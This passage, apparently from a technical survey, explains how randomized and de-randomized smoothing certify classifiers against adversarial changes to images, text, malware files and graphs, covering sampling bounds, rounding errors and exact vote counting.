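For discrete noise, running the base classifier on every possible copy would give p_A exactly, but there are usually far too many copies. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, count about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose the 45 visible pixels out of 784 in their earlier experiment on handwritten digits. Huang and colleagues note that with random deletion, the work grows exponentially with the sequence's length. A 50-word text with five visible words has only 2,118,760 masked copies, so an exact calculation is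 feasible, but it takes about 2,000 times as many model calls as a sample of 1,000.

### The sampling procedure

Cohen and colleagues set out the standard procedure for Gaussian noise, and Huang and colleagues use the same steps for deletion:

1. Draw a small sample of perturbed copies and note which class gets the most votes.
2. Draw a larger, fresh sample and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count.
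4. If the bound is above one half, use it in place of p_A to find the certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies in the first step and 100,000 in the second. The first sample can be small because a wrong choice rarely does harm. A class that is not the true winner has at most half of the votes, so the second sample will almost always lead to abstention.

The third step usually uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. The accepted probability of error, α, is typically 0.001. If the classifier assigns x of n copies to the class, the bound is the value of p_A at which the chance of a count of x or more is exactly α. A lower p_A would make a count that high even less likely.

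Suppose the true p_A for the film review is 0.92 and the smoothing distribution masks each word with probability 0.9. Certifying four changed words requires a p_A of 0.844, and certifying five requires 0.910, so the true value is enough for five. But if 920 of 1,000 sampled copies vote "negative", the lower bound on p_A is about 0.89, which is enough for only four. If 9,200 of 10,000 do, the bound rises to about 0.911, which is enough for five.

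The second sample must be fresh because the class that wins a sample may have won partly by luck. Suppose two classes each have half of the true vote. With a single sample, an unusually lopsided count in either direction would produce a false certificate, so the error probability would be 2α. With a fresh sample, only a lopsided count in favour of the class already chosen can produce one. Another solution is to use bounds that hold for all classes at once, but Levine and Feizi point out that the estimation error then increases with the number of classes.

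### How many samples a certificate needs

If all n copies vote the same way, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), because a class with this p_A would win all n votes with probability α. The table shows the result for independent masking at a rate of 0.9 and 99.9% confidence.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 5 |
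| 1,000 | 0.993 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 6 |

A radius of six requires a p_A of 0.969, which takes 217 votes if they are unanimous. With 1,000 copies, up to 15 can disagree and the radius is still six. More samples cannot certify a seventh token, because six is the maximum radius at this masking rate.

Masking therefore needs few samples to reach its maximum radius, but other kinds of noise can need many more. Under uniform replacement at the same rate with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, certifying a seventh changed token is possible in theory but takes about 110,000 unanimous votes. With bytes instead of tokens, about 545 are enough. Under Gaussian noise, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only about 3.8 times the noise's standard deviation.

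The sample size also explains why the median radius for malware detection at 99.5% deletion was one byte short of the maximum of 138. Even if the classifier gives all 4,000 copies of a file the same label, that isn't enough to certify 138 bytes with at least 95% confidence.

### What the confidence level covers

With α = 0.001, each run of the procedure on an input has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This is an error rate over repeated runs, whereas an issued certificate is either true or false. Voráček (2024) stresses in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that confidence intervals give no guarantee about an individual estimate after the fact. The 0.1% bound no longer holds if someone reruns the procedure until it certifies an input and reports only that run.

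The confidence level also applies to one input at a time. A test set of 1,000 inputs may have one false certificate on average. If errors on different inputs are independent, the chance of at least one can be as high as 63%. Lowering α to one in a million for each input gives 99.9% confidence that every certificate in the set is true. For masking, this raises the number of unanimous votes needed for a radius of six only from 217 to 433.

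Published certified accuracies are usually not corrected for inputs certified by mistake. Cohen and colleagues call theirs "approximate" because they count every input that the procedure classifies correctly and certifies, even if the certificate is wrong. They also show how to derive a lower bound on the true certified accuracy from this figure, and found that the difference between the two was negligible when α was small.

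### Abstention under attack

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, which counts votes from every possible copy of the input. A deployed system has to estimate g's answer from a sample of those copies, and it may abstain even when the certificate is true.

Suppose the attacker changes five words of the film review. With p_A = 0.92, the certificate guarantees "negative" about 51% of the vote on the changed review, so g still outputs "negative". But with such a narrow lead, a system with α = 0.001 may need about 25,000 copies to have an even chance of returning an answer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can force abstentions in this way. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

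Without an attack, the classifier abstains much less often. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per prediction, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while certifying an image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on one graphics processor.

### Using fewer model calls

A fixed sample of 100,000 copies is often wasteful, because a much smaller one may be enough to determine whether an input can be certified at the required radius. But a certifier can't keep checking an ordinary confidence bound and stop as soon as it is high enough, because each check is another chance of error. For the same reason, if 100,000 copies are too few, the certifier can't draw more and test again at the same α.

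Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which give a new interval as the sample grows and keep the probability that any of them is wrong below α. One version recalculates the interval only when the sample has doubled, and allows an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at the kth check. These probabilities add up to no more than α, however many checks there are.

A second version uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each vote. For each candidate value of p_A, the odds make the game fair if that value is correct. A gambler who starts a fair game with one unit has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α units. If the gambler's wealth reaches 1,000 units, the certifier can therefore reject the candidate value with 99.9% confidence.

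Voráček tested both versions on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. To decide whether an image was robust at a radius of 0.5, the betting version needed an average of 531 copies. An earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four fixed sample sizes in turn, needed 1,976. At a radius of 2, the two methods needed 2,130 and 4,623. The savings depend on the model. After retraining, the methods needed 2,206 and 4,150 copies at a radius of 0.5. These methods save calls when the radius is chosen in advance, but finding the largest radius that an input can support may still take a large sample.

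Voráček also improves the Clopper-Pearson bound. Since a sample of n copies has only n + 1 possible vote counts, the standard bound is usually more cautious than α requires. The improved version uses an extra random number to choose a value between the bounds for neighbouring counts, making the error rate exactly α. With this version, 100 unanimous votes in the masking example would certify six tokens instead of five in about 2.4% of runs.

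Estimating the strongest rival's share of the vote can increase the radius further. Lee and colleagues considered this statistically difficult, but Voráček argues that it can be done with little statistical loss. The certifier divides α between a lower bound for the winning class and an upper bound for the class with the second most votes in the sample. The upper bound also holds for all other rivals. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

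All these techniques use only the vote counts, so they work equally well for masked, replaced or shortened texts.

### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation. This rounding can affect both the calculated radius and the noisy copies.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) studied rounding errors in the radius. For a linear classifier, no change smaller than the exact radius can alter the class, but rounding sometimes makes the computed radius slightly too large. They searched perturbations of almost exactly the computed radius and found a successful attack within it for about half of their randomly generated linear classifiers. Rounding also affected the measured size of the perturbations, and when they used a safe upper bound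 on that size, the success rate fell to about 5%.

Their results for smoothing are harder to interpret. They attacked a Gaussian-smoothed classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, with α = 0.001. At the highest noise level, the attack succeeded on 21.11% of certified images when the classifier used 100 copies, and on 4.79% when it used 10,000. If rounding were the main cause, more copies should have made little difference. The attack tried 1,000 slightly different perturbations per image and counted as successful if any changed the sampled vote. With so many attempts, a narrow majority can flip by chance even if g's true answer stays the same. The researchers say they did not study how their success rate relates to the sampling error, so these figures don't show that rounding invalidated the smoothing certificates.

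Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is sure to contain the exact value. The certifier reports the lower end of the range for the radius. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero. The problem is much smaller for discrete inputs, because distances are whole numbers. Rounding could change a certificate only if the bound on p_A were almost equal to a threshold, and the certifier can prevent this by rounding the bound down and the threshold up.

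Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found a more serious problem in the noisy copies. When a computer adds Gaussian noise to a pixel value, rounding leaves traces of the original value. They built a base classifier that tests for these traces by subtracting 210/255 from the noisy value, adding it back and checking whether the result is unchanged. Almost all noisy copies of 210/255 pass this test, compared with only 46% of those of 0. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

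The certificate fails because the proof relies on similar inputs sharing many noisy copies, and in floating-point arithmetic they may share almost none. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein could find another differing by at most 2/255 in each value, yet a noisy copy of the first had at most a 2 in 10 million chance of being a possible noisy copy of the second. They used this to construct a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, each of which had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could pass a certification test this way if it knew the test images.

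Their repair uses noisy values rounded to a fixed grid of whole pixel levels. It draws these rounded values directly, using random integers and a table of probabilities computed to high precision, instead of adding noise and then rounding. The radius around 210/255 then falls to 0.6, so it no longer reaches 0. When all images shared the same noise samples, certification on CIFAR-10 took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 before the repair. Without sharing, it took 31.70 seconds. Sharing the samples keeps each certificate valid, but errors on different images are no longer independent.

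The repair barely changed the certified accuracy of the ordinary image classifiers that Voráček and Hein tested. The false certificates came from classifiers built to exploit rounding, and there is no evidence that normal training produces them. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for any base classifier, so the standard procedure for Gaussian noise is unsound without the repair.

Masking, deletion and replacement avoid this problem because they never add noise to a number, so rounding leaves no traces in their copies. The repair makes the noise in Gaussian smoothing discrete, which in effect gives it the same property. But *Text-CRS* adds Gaussian noise to word embeddings to certify insertions, so the problem applies to that part of the method.

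For every kind of noise, the guarantee still requires independent random draws and a base classifier whose answers don't depend on earlier calls. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards, which would easily obtain false certificates. A language model that chooses its words at random can meet the requirement on the classifier, but an online service that replaces the model between certification and use does not.

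## How does de-randomised smoothing replace sampling by an exact count?

De-randomised smoothing uses so few perturbed copies of an input that the base classifier can process them all instead of a sample. The vote counts are therefore exact, and the certificate holds with certainty. Levine and Feizi developed the method for adversarial patches on images, where the attacker may change every pixel inside a small square.

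### Blocks and bands of an image

Random masking can in principle certify against a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, which changes 25 pixels, but it works badly in practice. On CIFAR-10, where images have 32 × 32 pixels, Levine and Feizi certified 13.28% of images when each copy showed 25 random pixels, and none when it showed 50 or more. Pixels scattered over the image are very likely to include some from the patch, and the chance is about 97% if a copy shows 128 random pixels.

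If the 128 visible pixels instead form a vertical band four pixels wide, most bands miss the patch. There are 32 possible bands, one starting at each column, and a band that runs off the right edge continues from the left. A patch five pixels wide touches eight of them, or 25%.

In general, a patch m pixels wide that starts at column i touches every band of width s that starts between columns i − s + 1 and i + m − 1. That makes m + s − 1 bands, wherever the patch is. Levine and Feizi call this method band smoothing. In block smoothing, each copy shows an s × s pixel square, and the patch touches (m + s − 1)² possible squares.

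Let n_c be the number of bands on which the base classifier votes for class c. The attacker can take at most m + s − 1 votes from the winning class and give at most the same number to a rival. The answer therefore can't change if, for every rival class r,

n_c ≥ n_r + 2(m + s − 1),

with one more vote required if a tie would go to r. Levine and Feizi number the classes and settle ties in favour of the lower number. With m = 5 and s = 4, the winning class needs a lead of 16 votes, or 17 over a rival with a lower number. The proof requires only that the base classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same band.

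Wider bands show more of the image, but the patch touches more of them. The next table gives results for 5 × 5 patches on 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images.

| Band width | Bands touched, of 32 | Lead needed | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.58% | 50.94% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.04% | 58.08% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.68% | 52.90% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.26% | 45.12% |

At a width of 11, an image needs an almost unanimous vote to be certified, yet 45% of images still are. The best width hardly depended on patch size, so one trained network can be used for a range of patch sizes. Blocks did slightly worse than bands on CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on handwritten digits, where the best certified accuracy was 44.04% for blocks and 53.22% for bands.

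On separate test images, bands of width four reached a certified accuracy of 57.58% on CIFAR-10, with 83.82% accuracy on unaltered images. The earlier certified defence, by Chiang and colleagues, used interval bound propagation and reached a certified accuracy of 30.3%, with 47.8% on unaltered images. That method remained better on handwritten digits, with a certified accuracy of 60.4% against 52.44%. Chiang and colleagues did not expect it to scale to ImageNet, where Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of images against 42 × 42 pixel patches, with 44.6% accuracy on unaltered images. The best defence without a proof kept about 14% accuracy under a real attack of that size, but its accuracy on unaltered images was much higher, at 71%.

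The guarantee covers only patches. When Levine and Feizi attacked their classifier by changing every pixel slightly, which affects all bands at once, it was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### What exact counting adds

Band smoothing needs 32 model calls for a CIFAR-10 image, while random masking needs 10,000 to 100,000. To measure how exact counting affects certified accuracy, Levine and Feizi compared it with a version that draws bands at random and uses the standard sampling procedure, with 10,000 copies and 95% confidence. They separately tested the effect of letting the base classifier abstain. The table gives the certified accuracy at the best band width for each version.

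| Version | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random bands, sampled votes | 16.32% | 50.38% |
| All bands, one vote each | 22.20% | 57.36% |
| All bands, abstention allowed | 53.22% | 58.08% |

Exact counting alone therefore adds about six percentage points on digits and seven on CIFAR-10. Little of this gain can come from removing the sampling error. With 10,000 copies, the lower bound on p_A is usually less than one percentage point below the true value, while a single band accounts for 3.1 points on CIFAR-10. The error therefore rarely changes whether an image passes.

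The larger effect must come from the rivals' votes. The sampled version assumes that a single rival receives every vote the winning class does not, so with bands of width four the winning class needs at least 25 of the 32 votes. Exact counts give each rival's actual total. An image with 22 votes for "ship", five for "truck" and five spread over other classes has a lead of 17, which is enough to certify it. A sampled method that also estimates the strongest rival's share, as Voráček proposes, could probably recover much of the gain.

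In the version with abstention, the classifier votes on each band for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, so a band may produce no votes or several. The proof still works because each band adds at most one vote to each class. Abstention helps greatly with digits because many bands are entirely black, and a classifier that had to vote on them would choose an arbitrary class. Bands of a photograph always contain some information, which may be why abstention made little difference on CIFAR-10.

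### Windows of a text

The same count works for a sequence. Suppose a text has 60 tokens and the base classifier takes five neighbouring tokens at a time as input. If the windows wrap around from the end of the text to the beginning, there are 60 of them, and every token appears in exactly five. The exact vote then takes 60 model calls, whereas an exact vote over every possible set of five tokens would take 5,461,512.

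If the attacker replaces three adjacent tokens, seven windows contain at least one of them, just as a patch three pixels wide touches seven bands of width five. The winning class therefore needs a lead of 14 votes. With two classes, 37 votes against 23 are enough if ties go to the winning class. If the three replaced tokens are far apart, they touch up to 15 windows, and the class needs a lead of 30, or 45 votes against 15.

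With random masking and five visible tokens, the threshold is the same whether the replacements are adjacent or scattered. Certifying any three replacements requires a p_A of more than 0.733, or about 44 votes in 60. Windows are slightly worse than random masking against scattered changes and much better against adjacent ones. If ties go to the rival, a unanimous vote over the windows certifies up to 25 adjacent replacements but only five scattered ones.

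### Insertions and deletions

A scheme that needs less computation cuts the 60 tokens into 12 fixed chunks of five, so the model reads each token only once. Three adjacent replacements touch at most two chunks, so the winning class needs a lead of four votes out of 12. But if the attacker inserts one token at the start, every later token moves one place to the right, and each chunk after the first now begins with the token that used to end the previous one. All 12 chunks have changed, so the winning class could lose every vote.

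An insertion leaves the contents of most sliding windows unchanged. With windows of five tokens, inserting a token between two others removes only the four windows that contained both neighbours and adds five that contain the new token. The other 56 move, but their votes can't change provided that the base classifier sees only the tokens in a window and isn't told its position. The table gives the resulting leads needed for windows of this size. One more vote is needed if ties go to the rival.

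| Attacker's change | Old windows lost | New windows | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token replaced | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| One token inserted | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| One token deleted | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Three adjacent tokens replaced | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Three scattered tokens replaced | up to 15 | up to 15 | 30 |
| 20 tokens inserted in one place | 4 | 24 | 28 |

Each edit reduces the lead by at most ten votes, so a lead of 30 guarantees that the prediction survives any mix of three edits. Sliding windows therefore give a certificate for edit distance, as random deletion does, but without sampling error.

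Using a window at every position takes a lot of computation for long inputs, because each window needs its own model call. A 1 MB file has about a million 512-byte windows but only 2,048 fixed chunks of the same size. Malware detectors therefore use fixed chunks and have to handle insertions another way.

### DRSM

Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DRSM*, applied exact counting to MalConv, the network that Huang and colleagues smoothed by random deletion. They divided its input of 2 MB into between four and 24 equal windows that do not overlap, and classified each separately. A change to p neighbouring bytes touches at most

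Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1

windows of w bytes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra window allows for a change that crosses a boundary. A file classified as malware is certified if the malware votes exceed the benign votes by at least 2Δ, with ties counting as malware.

For testing, Saha and colleagues collected about 15,500 benign programs from free download sites and as many malicious ones from the VirusShare repository, all in 2022. A MalConv network trained on older files misclassified 12.22% of these benign programs, which suggests they are a harder test than the older collections. The table gives accuracy on the test files. Certified accuracy is for changes that touch two windows, the smallest number the formula allows.

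| Windows | Size of each | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary MalConv) | 2 MB | 98.61% | – |
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.17% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% |

The 40.85% certified accuracy with eight windows applies to any change of up to about 256 KB in one place, while the 53.97% with 24 windows applies only up to about 85 KB. Saha and colleagues also state that their models certify between 37% and 64% of files against a 200 KB change. The 64% contradicts the results in the table. A 200 KB change touches at least two windows in the worst case, so no model can certify more files against it than the table shows.

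Small files probably explain much of the low certified accuracy. MalConv pads files shorter than 2 MB, and DRSM ignores the padding when it counts votes. A certificate against changes to two windows requires a lead of four votes, so with 256 KB windows a malicious file can be certified only if it is larger than 768 KB.

Saha and colleagues include inserted bytes in their threat model, but their formula counts only the windows that the altered bytes overlap. Bytes inserted in the middle of a file also shift every byte after them. The proof therefore covers only bytes that are overwritten or added at the end.

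In tests on 200 malicious files, an attack that appends bytes succeeded on 82.5% of files against ordinary MalConv, 10% against DRSM with four windows and 7% against DRSM with eight. An attack that enlarges a header near the start of the file succeeded on 98% against MalConv and 1% to 72% against the DRSM models. The higher success rates against DRSM are consistent with the gap in the proof, since enlarging a header moves the rest of the file.

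### Chunks that stay aligned

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) extends fixed chunks to many insertions. A Windows program consists of headers and several sections, such as those for code and data. Before cutting a file into chunks, the method pads the headers and each section with zero bytes to a multiple of the chunk size, so that every section starts a new chunk. If the attacker enlarges one section or adds a new one, the chunks of the other sections keep their contents.

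This works when the attacker adds bytes at the end of a section, between sections, in a new section or at the end of the file. It does not work for bytes inserted inside a section, which shift the rest of it. Such insertions are also difficult for the attacker, because moving code or data can stop a program from working.

Gibert and colleagues used chunks of 512 to 4,096 bytes, much smaller than DRSM's. Their data came from BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020. They kept only files of up to 1 MB, which left 39,360 benign and 37,742 malicious files. They trained the network on the older files, using one randomly placed chunk of each file at a time, and tested it on the newest. With 512-byte chunks, MalConv reached 96.06% accuracy on unaltered test files, compared with 96.96% for the ordinary version. The next table gives the 512-byte version's certified accuracy by the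 size of the attacker's change relative to the original file.

| Size of change | Bytes overwritten in one place | Bytes inserted in one place |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 95.83% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 90% | – | 43.06% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

Gibert and colleagues require a lead of 2Δ votes to certify against overwritten bytes and Δ against inserted ones, where Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 and z is the chunk size. The lead for inserted bytes is smaller because they add votes for the rival class but leave most of the original votes in place.

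The rule for insertions requires a lead that is one vote too small. For example, a file may have two chunks of 512 bytes, the second with one byte free, that both vote "malware". If the attacker appends two bytes, the formula gives Δ = 2, which equals the lead, so the file is certified. But the first new byte completes the second chunk and may switch its vote to "benign", and the other starts a third chunk that may also vote "benign", in which case malware loses by one vote to two. Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 corrects the rule. This matters for very small files, but one vote makes little difference to a file with hundreds of chunks, so the figures in the table are probably close to correct.

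Small chunks also explain why these results are so much better than DRSM's. A file of 250 KB has 500 chunks of 512 bytes but only one window of 256 KB. Saha and colleagues found that smaller windows reduced accuracy, to 90.24% at 85 KB, but Gibert and colleagues kept about 96% with chunks more than a hundred times smaller. The two teams used different files and training methods, so the cause of this difference in accuracy is unclear. One likely factor is that errors on single chunks matter less when there are hundreds of votes.

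Gibert and colleagues compare their guarantee favourably with that of random deletion, whose certified radius of 128 bytes they consider too small for real attacks. But that radius covers 128 edits anywhere in the file, including bytes inserted inside a section. A chunk-based certificate can match it only for overwritten bytes. In a 250 KB file, 128 scattered bytes can touch 128 of the 500 chunks, so the certificate requires a lead of 256 votes (378 against 122).

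Their tests of actual attacks used 500 malicious files. When an attack inserted 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section, ordinary MalConv's detection rate fell from 94.2% to 35.6%. The rate stayed at 96.6% with chunks of 512 bytes and was 77.2% with random deletion. After an attack that combined several kinds of insertion, the three rates were 33.0%, 85.2% and 66.0%, in the same order. The comparison is unfair to random deletion because Gibert and colleagues deleted only 3% of bytes, whereas the certificates of Huang and colleagues come from deletion rates of 90% and above.

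Exact counting added little computing time because the network reads each byte only once. On a graphics processor, the chunked version of MalConv took 0.024 seconds per file, while ordinary MalConv took 0.021 and random deletion with just 20 copies took 0.028.

Its main weakness is that malware authors can add as many chunks as they like. They can easily double the size of a small malicious program without changing what it does. No certificate covers inserted content as large as the original file, and Gibert and colleagues found that detection fell sharply when they added that much benign code.

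### Sampled smoothing over file features

Some malware work still uses sampling. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) smooths a classifier that takes 2,381 numbers extracted from each program, such as byte frequencies and header fields. It sorts these features into groups of about 50. Each perturbed copy keeps 80% of the groups, sets the rest to zero and adds Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining features. A vote over the classifier's outputs on 50 copies gives the final label, and Cohen and colleagues' formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), gives the certified radius, with a lower bound in place of p_A.

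That formula requires Gaussian noise on every number. Here, each feature keeps its exact value in about 72% of the copies. If the attacker changes a feature, even slightly, the copies that keep its new value cannot come from the original file. Even a unanimous vote on the original then guarantees the winning class only 28% of the vote on the changed file, so the stated radii are not proven. A valid radius would also be hard to interpret, because it would limit the change in the features, and editing one byte can alter several features.

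The measured accuracies are high, but they are weak evidence of how well the classifier withstands worst-case attacks. Giri and colleagues rewrote malicious programs with a tool that changes the code while preserving its function. The unsmoothed classifier still detected 99.80% of them, and the smoothed one 99.86%. The difference was large only when the researchers added random noise to the features. With 40% of the groups affected, detection was 84.14% without smoothing and 99.60% with it. However, the smoothed classifier had trained on similar noise, and an attacker would look for the most damaging change instead of making random ones.

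### The cost of seeing one piece at a time

Exact counting is possible because each vote depends on one small piece of the input, so the base classifier can't use anything that links distant pieces. According to Gibert and colleagues, a detector that reads chunks can't learn patterns in the overall structure of a program. They see some benefit in this, because ordinary detectors tend to rely on accidental features of the headers in their training data. A simple majority also gives every chunk an equal vote, although Saha and colleagues note that headers usually contain more useful evidence than data sections.

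The loss will probably be greater for text, where the meaning of one sentence often depends on another. Suppose a review praises the cast, the music and the photography but concludes that the film is boring. Most windows of five words contain only praise, so the smoothed classifier may return "positive" and even certify that answer. The accuracies on images and programs give little indication of how often this would happen.

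Random masking also hides most of the text, but it loses different information. With five visible words out of 60, both words of any given pair are visible in only 0.56% of copies, however far apart they are. Sliding windows show two neighbouring words together in four windows out of 60, or 6.7%, but never show two words more than four places apart. The windows therefore preserve phrases such as "not good" better than random masking does, but lose more of the links between sentences.

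Levine and Feizi tried to recover some of the lost context by showing two or more separate pieces of a digit in each copy. To limit the number of combinations, they allowed only pieces aligned to a fixed grid. Two blocks of 4 × 4 pixels gave a certified accuracy of 43.40%, just below the 44.04% of the best single block. Two bands gave 39.18%, far below the 53.22% of one band.

Wider windows also give the classifier more context, but each changed token then affects more votes. If windows contain 20 of the 60 tokens, one replacement affects 20 windows, so certifying against it requires a lead of 40 votes. With windows of 30 tokens, even a unanimous vote certifies against one replacement only if ties go to the winning class. No certificate is possible with wider windows.

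## What other ways are there to certify discrete inputs without sampling?

An exact vote count needs only a small set of perturbed copies and a limit on how many of them each change can affect. Windows and chunks meet these conditions while keeping neighbouring parts of the input together, but researchers have also met them by scattering the input over fixed groups and by choosing noise with few possible outcomes. For some models, a computer can add up the votes without running the model on every copy. Erase-and-check, which screens prompts to chat models, doesn't use a vote.

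### Words grouped by a hash

A hash function turns a string into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses one to assign every word to one of m groups. The group depends only on the word itself, so "actually" goes to the same group wherever it occurs. This splits a text into m shorter texts. A separate classifier reads each one, and the majority of the m votes decides the label.

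TextGuard is designed for attacks on training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts a trigger word such as "actually" into some training texts and labels them with a chosen class. A model trained on these texts then assigns that class to any text containing the trigger. TextGuard assigns each distinct word to a group, splits every training text accordingly, and trains one classifier on each group. A trigger made of k different words can therefore reach at most k groups, however many texts the attacker has altered. The other classifiers receive none of the trigger words, either in training or in use.

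Some attackers use a sentence structure as the trigger, as in "When it comes to this film, it is full of charm." To counter this, Pei and colleagues sort the words in each group by a fixed ID number, which removes all information about their original order.

Earlier certified defences divided whole training texts among the classifiers, so each altered text could corrupt one of them. According to Pei and colleagues, those defences tolerate only a very small share of altered texts, such as less than 1%. On film-review sentences, an attack that inserted trigger words without changing any labels succeeded 17.54% of the time against TextGuard and more than 90% of the time against every uncertified defence they tested. If the attacker also changes the labels, the wrong label goes to every group, so counting the groups that contain a trigger no longer accounts for the attack's full effect.

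The drawback is that each classifier receives only a small, scrambled part of the text. With nine groups, "not" and "good" have a one in nine chance of landing in the same group, and even then their order is lost.

The same vote can certify predictions against changes made to a text after training. Suppose the votes from nine groups of words split 8 to 1. If a change disturbs three groups, the winning class still has at least five votes against four, but disturbing four groups could reverse the result. The certificate therefore depends on how the words are grouped. The table compares grouping by the word itself with grouping by position, where the first group contains the 1st, 10th and 19th words, and so on.

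| Attacker's change | Groups disturbed, by word | Groups disturbed, by position |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | up to 2 | 1 |
| One word inserted or deleted | 1 | up to 9 |
| The same word inserted 20 times | 1 | up to 9 |
| All words reordered | 0 | up to 9 |

When words are grouped by the word itself, replacing "found" with "discovered" removes a word from one group and usually adds a word to another, so this method certifies only one replacement, while grouping by position certifies three. Grouping by word also certifies three insertions, but grouping by position can't certify any, because a word inserted at the start moves every later word into the next group.

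### Edges and nodes of a graph

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies hash grouping to classifiers of whole graphs, such as molecules. The hash takes the ID numbers of an edge's two nodes and assigns the edge to one of 30 groups. Each group forms a subgraph with all the nodes and their attributes but only that group's edges. The same base classifier votes on each subgraph, so adding or deleting an edge can change only one vote. A unanimous vote certifies the prediction against changes to up to 14 edges, or 15 if the winning class also wins ties.

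To certify changes to node attributes, Xia and colleagues instead divide the nodes into 30 groups. For each group, they make a subgraph by setting the attributes of all nodes outside the group to zero. Combining this with the division of edges gives 900 subgraphs and covers changes to both edges and node attributes. Each changed edge or node then affects 30 subgraphs, so the extra votes don't raise the maximum radius.

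The published formula for the radius can be one too high. For an 8 to 1 vote in which the winning class also wins ties, it permits four disturbed subgraphs, which could turn the vote into 4 to 5. If the experiments used this formula, some of the reported radii are one edge too large.

Xia and colleagues tested their method on eight collections of graphs and report higher certified accuracy than three sampling methods in most cases. One of these was the method from *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, which does well on sparse graphs because it can delete many edges while adding few. Xia and colleagues set the probabilities of deleting and adding an edge both to 0.3, which removes this advantage, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method performs at its best.

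GNNCert's saving in computation is clearer. The sampling methods classified 1,000 noisy copies of each graph, while GNNCert classified 30 subgraphs. On MUTAG, a collection of molecules, testing took 8 seconds with GNNCert and between 25 and 48 seconds with the others. When Xia and colleagues also limited the sampling methods to 30 copies, their certified radii fell significantly. Dividing the edges into more groups can let GNNCert tolerate more disturbed votes, but it leaves fewer edges in each subgraph.

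An attacker who deletes a node also removes all its edges, which may belong to several groups. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) compares grouping by edge with grouping by node. Deleting a node with three edges can affect three votes when grouping by edge, but only one when grouping by node. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends both schemes to attacks on training data. With grouping by node, a node controlled by the attacker can have any number of edges. The paper reports certificates for at most 25 arbitrary changes when classifying nodes and 30 when classifying graphs, but certified accuracy is lower at these sizes than at small ones.

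### Noise with few distinct outcomes

Digital images are also discrete, because each pixel has a whole-number brightness level, usually from 0 to 255. In 2021, Levine and Feizi proposed splitting noise for such inputs. It cuts the brightness scale at regular intervals, say every 100 levels, and gives the base classifier only the interval each pixel falls into. A single random draw fixes the cuts for all pixels, and it has only 100 possible outcomes. An image therefore has only 100 perturbed copies, and the classifier can process them all.

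Changing a pixel by one level moves it across a cut in exactly one of these copies. A total change of r levels therefore affects at most r copies, whether the attacker changes one pixel or many. If 80 copies vote "ship" and 20 vote "truck", the lead of 60 certifies a total change of 30 levels, provided ties go to "ship".

Lee and colleagues' formula for uniform noise gives the same radius when γ = 50 and p_A = 0.8. But their method draws noise independently for each pixel, which produces far too many copies to count. Splitting noise can use one draw for the whole image because the proof only adds up the copies that each changed pixel affects.

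When applied to bits, splitting noise divides them into fixed groups. A bit is visible only in the copy with a cut between 0 and 1. If the cuts are shifted by different fixed amounts for different bits, each copy shows one group of bits and hides the rest. The drawback is also the same, since with 100 copies the classifier sees about 1% of the bits at a time.

### Models simple enough to average exactly

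If the base classifier has a simple structure, we can calculate p_A exactly even when the number of copies is enormous. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) does this for tabular data such as medical records. A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and returns one of two scores. The ensemble averages the scores of many stumps and chooses class 1 if the average exceeds 0.5.

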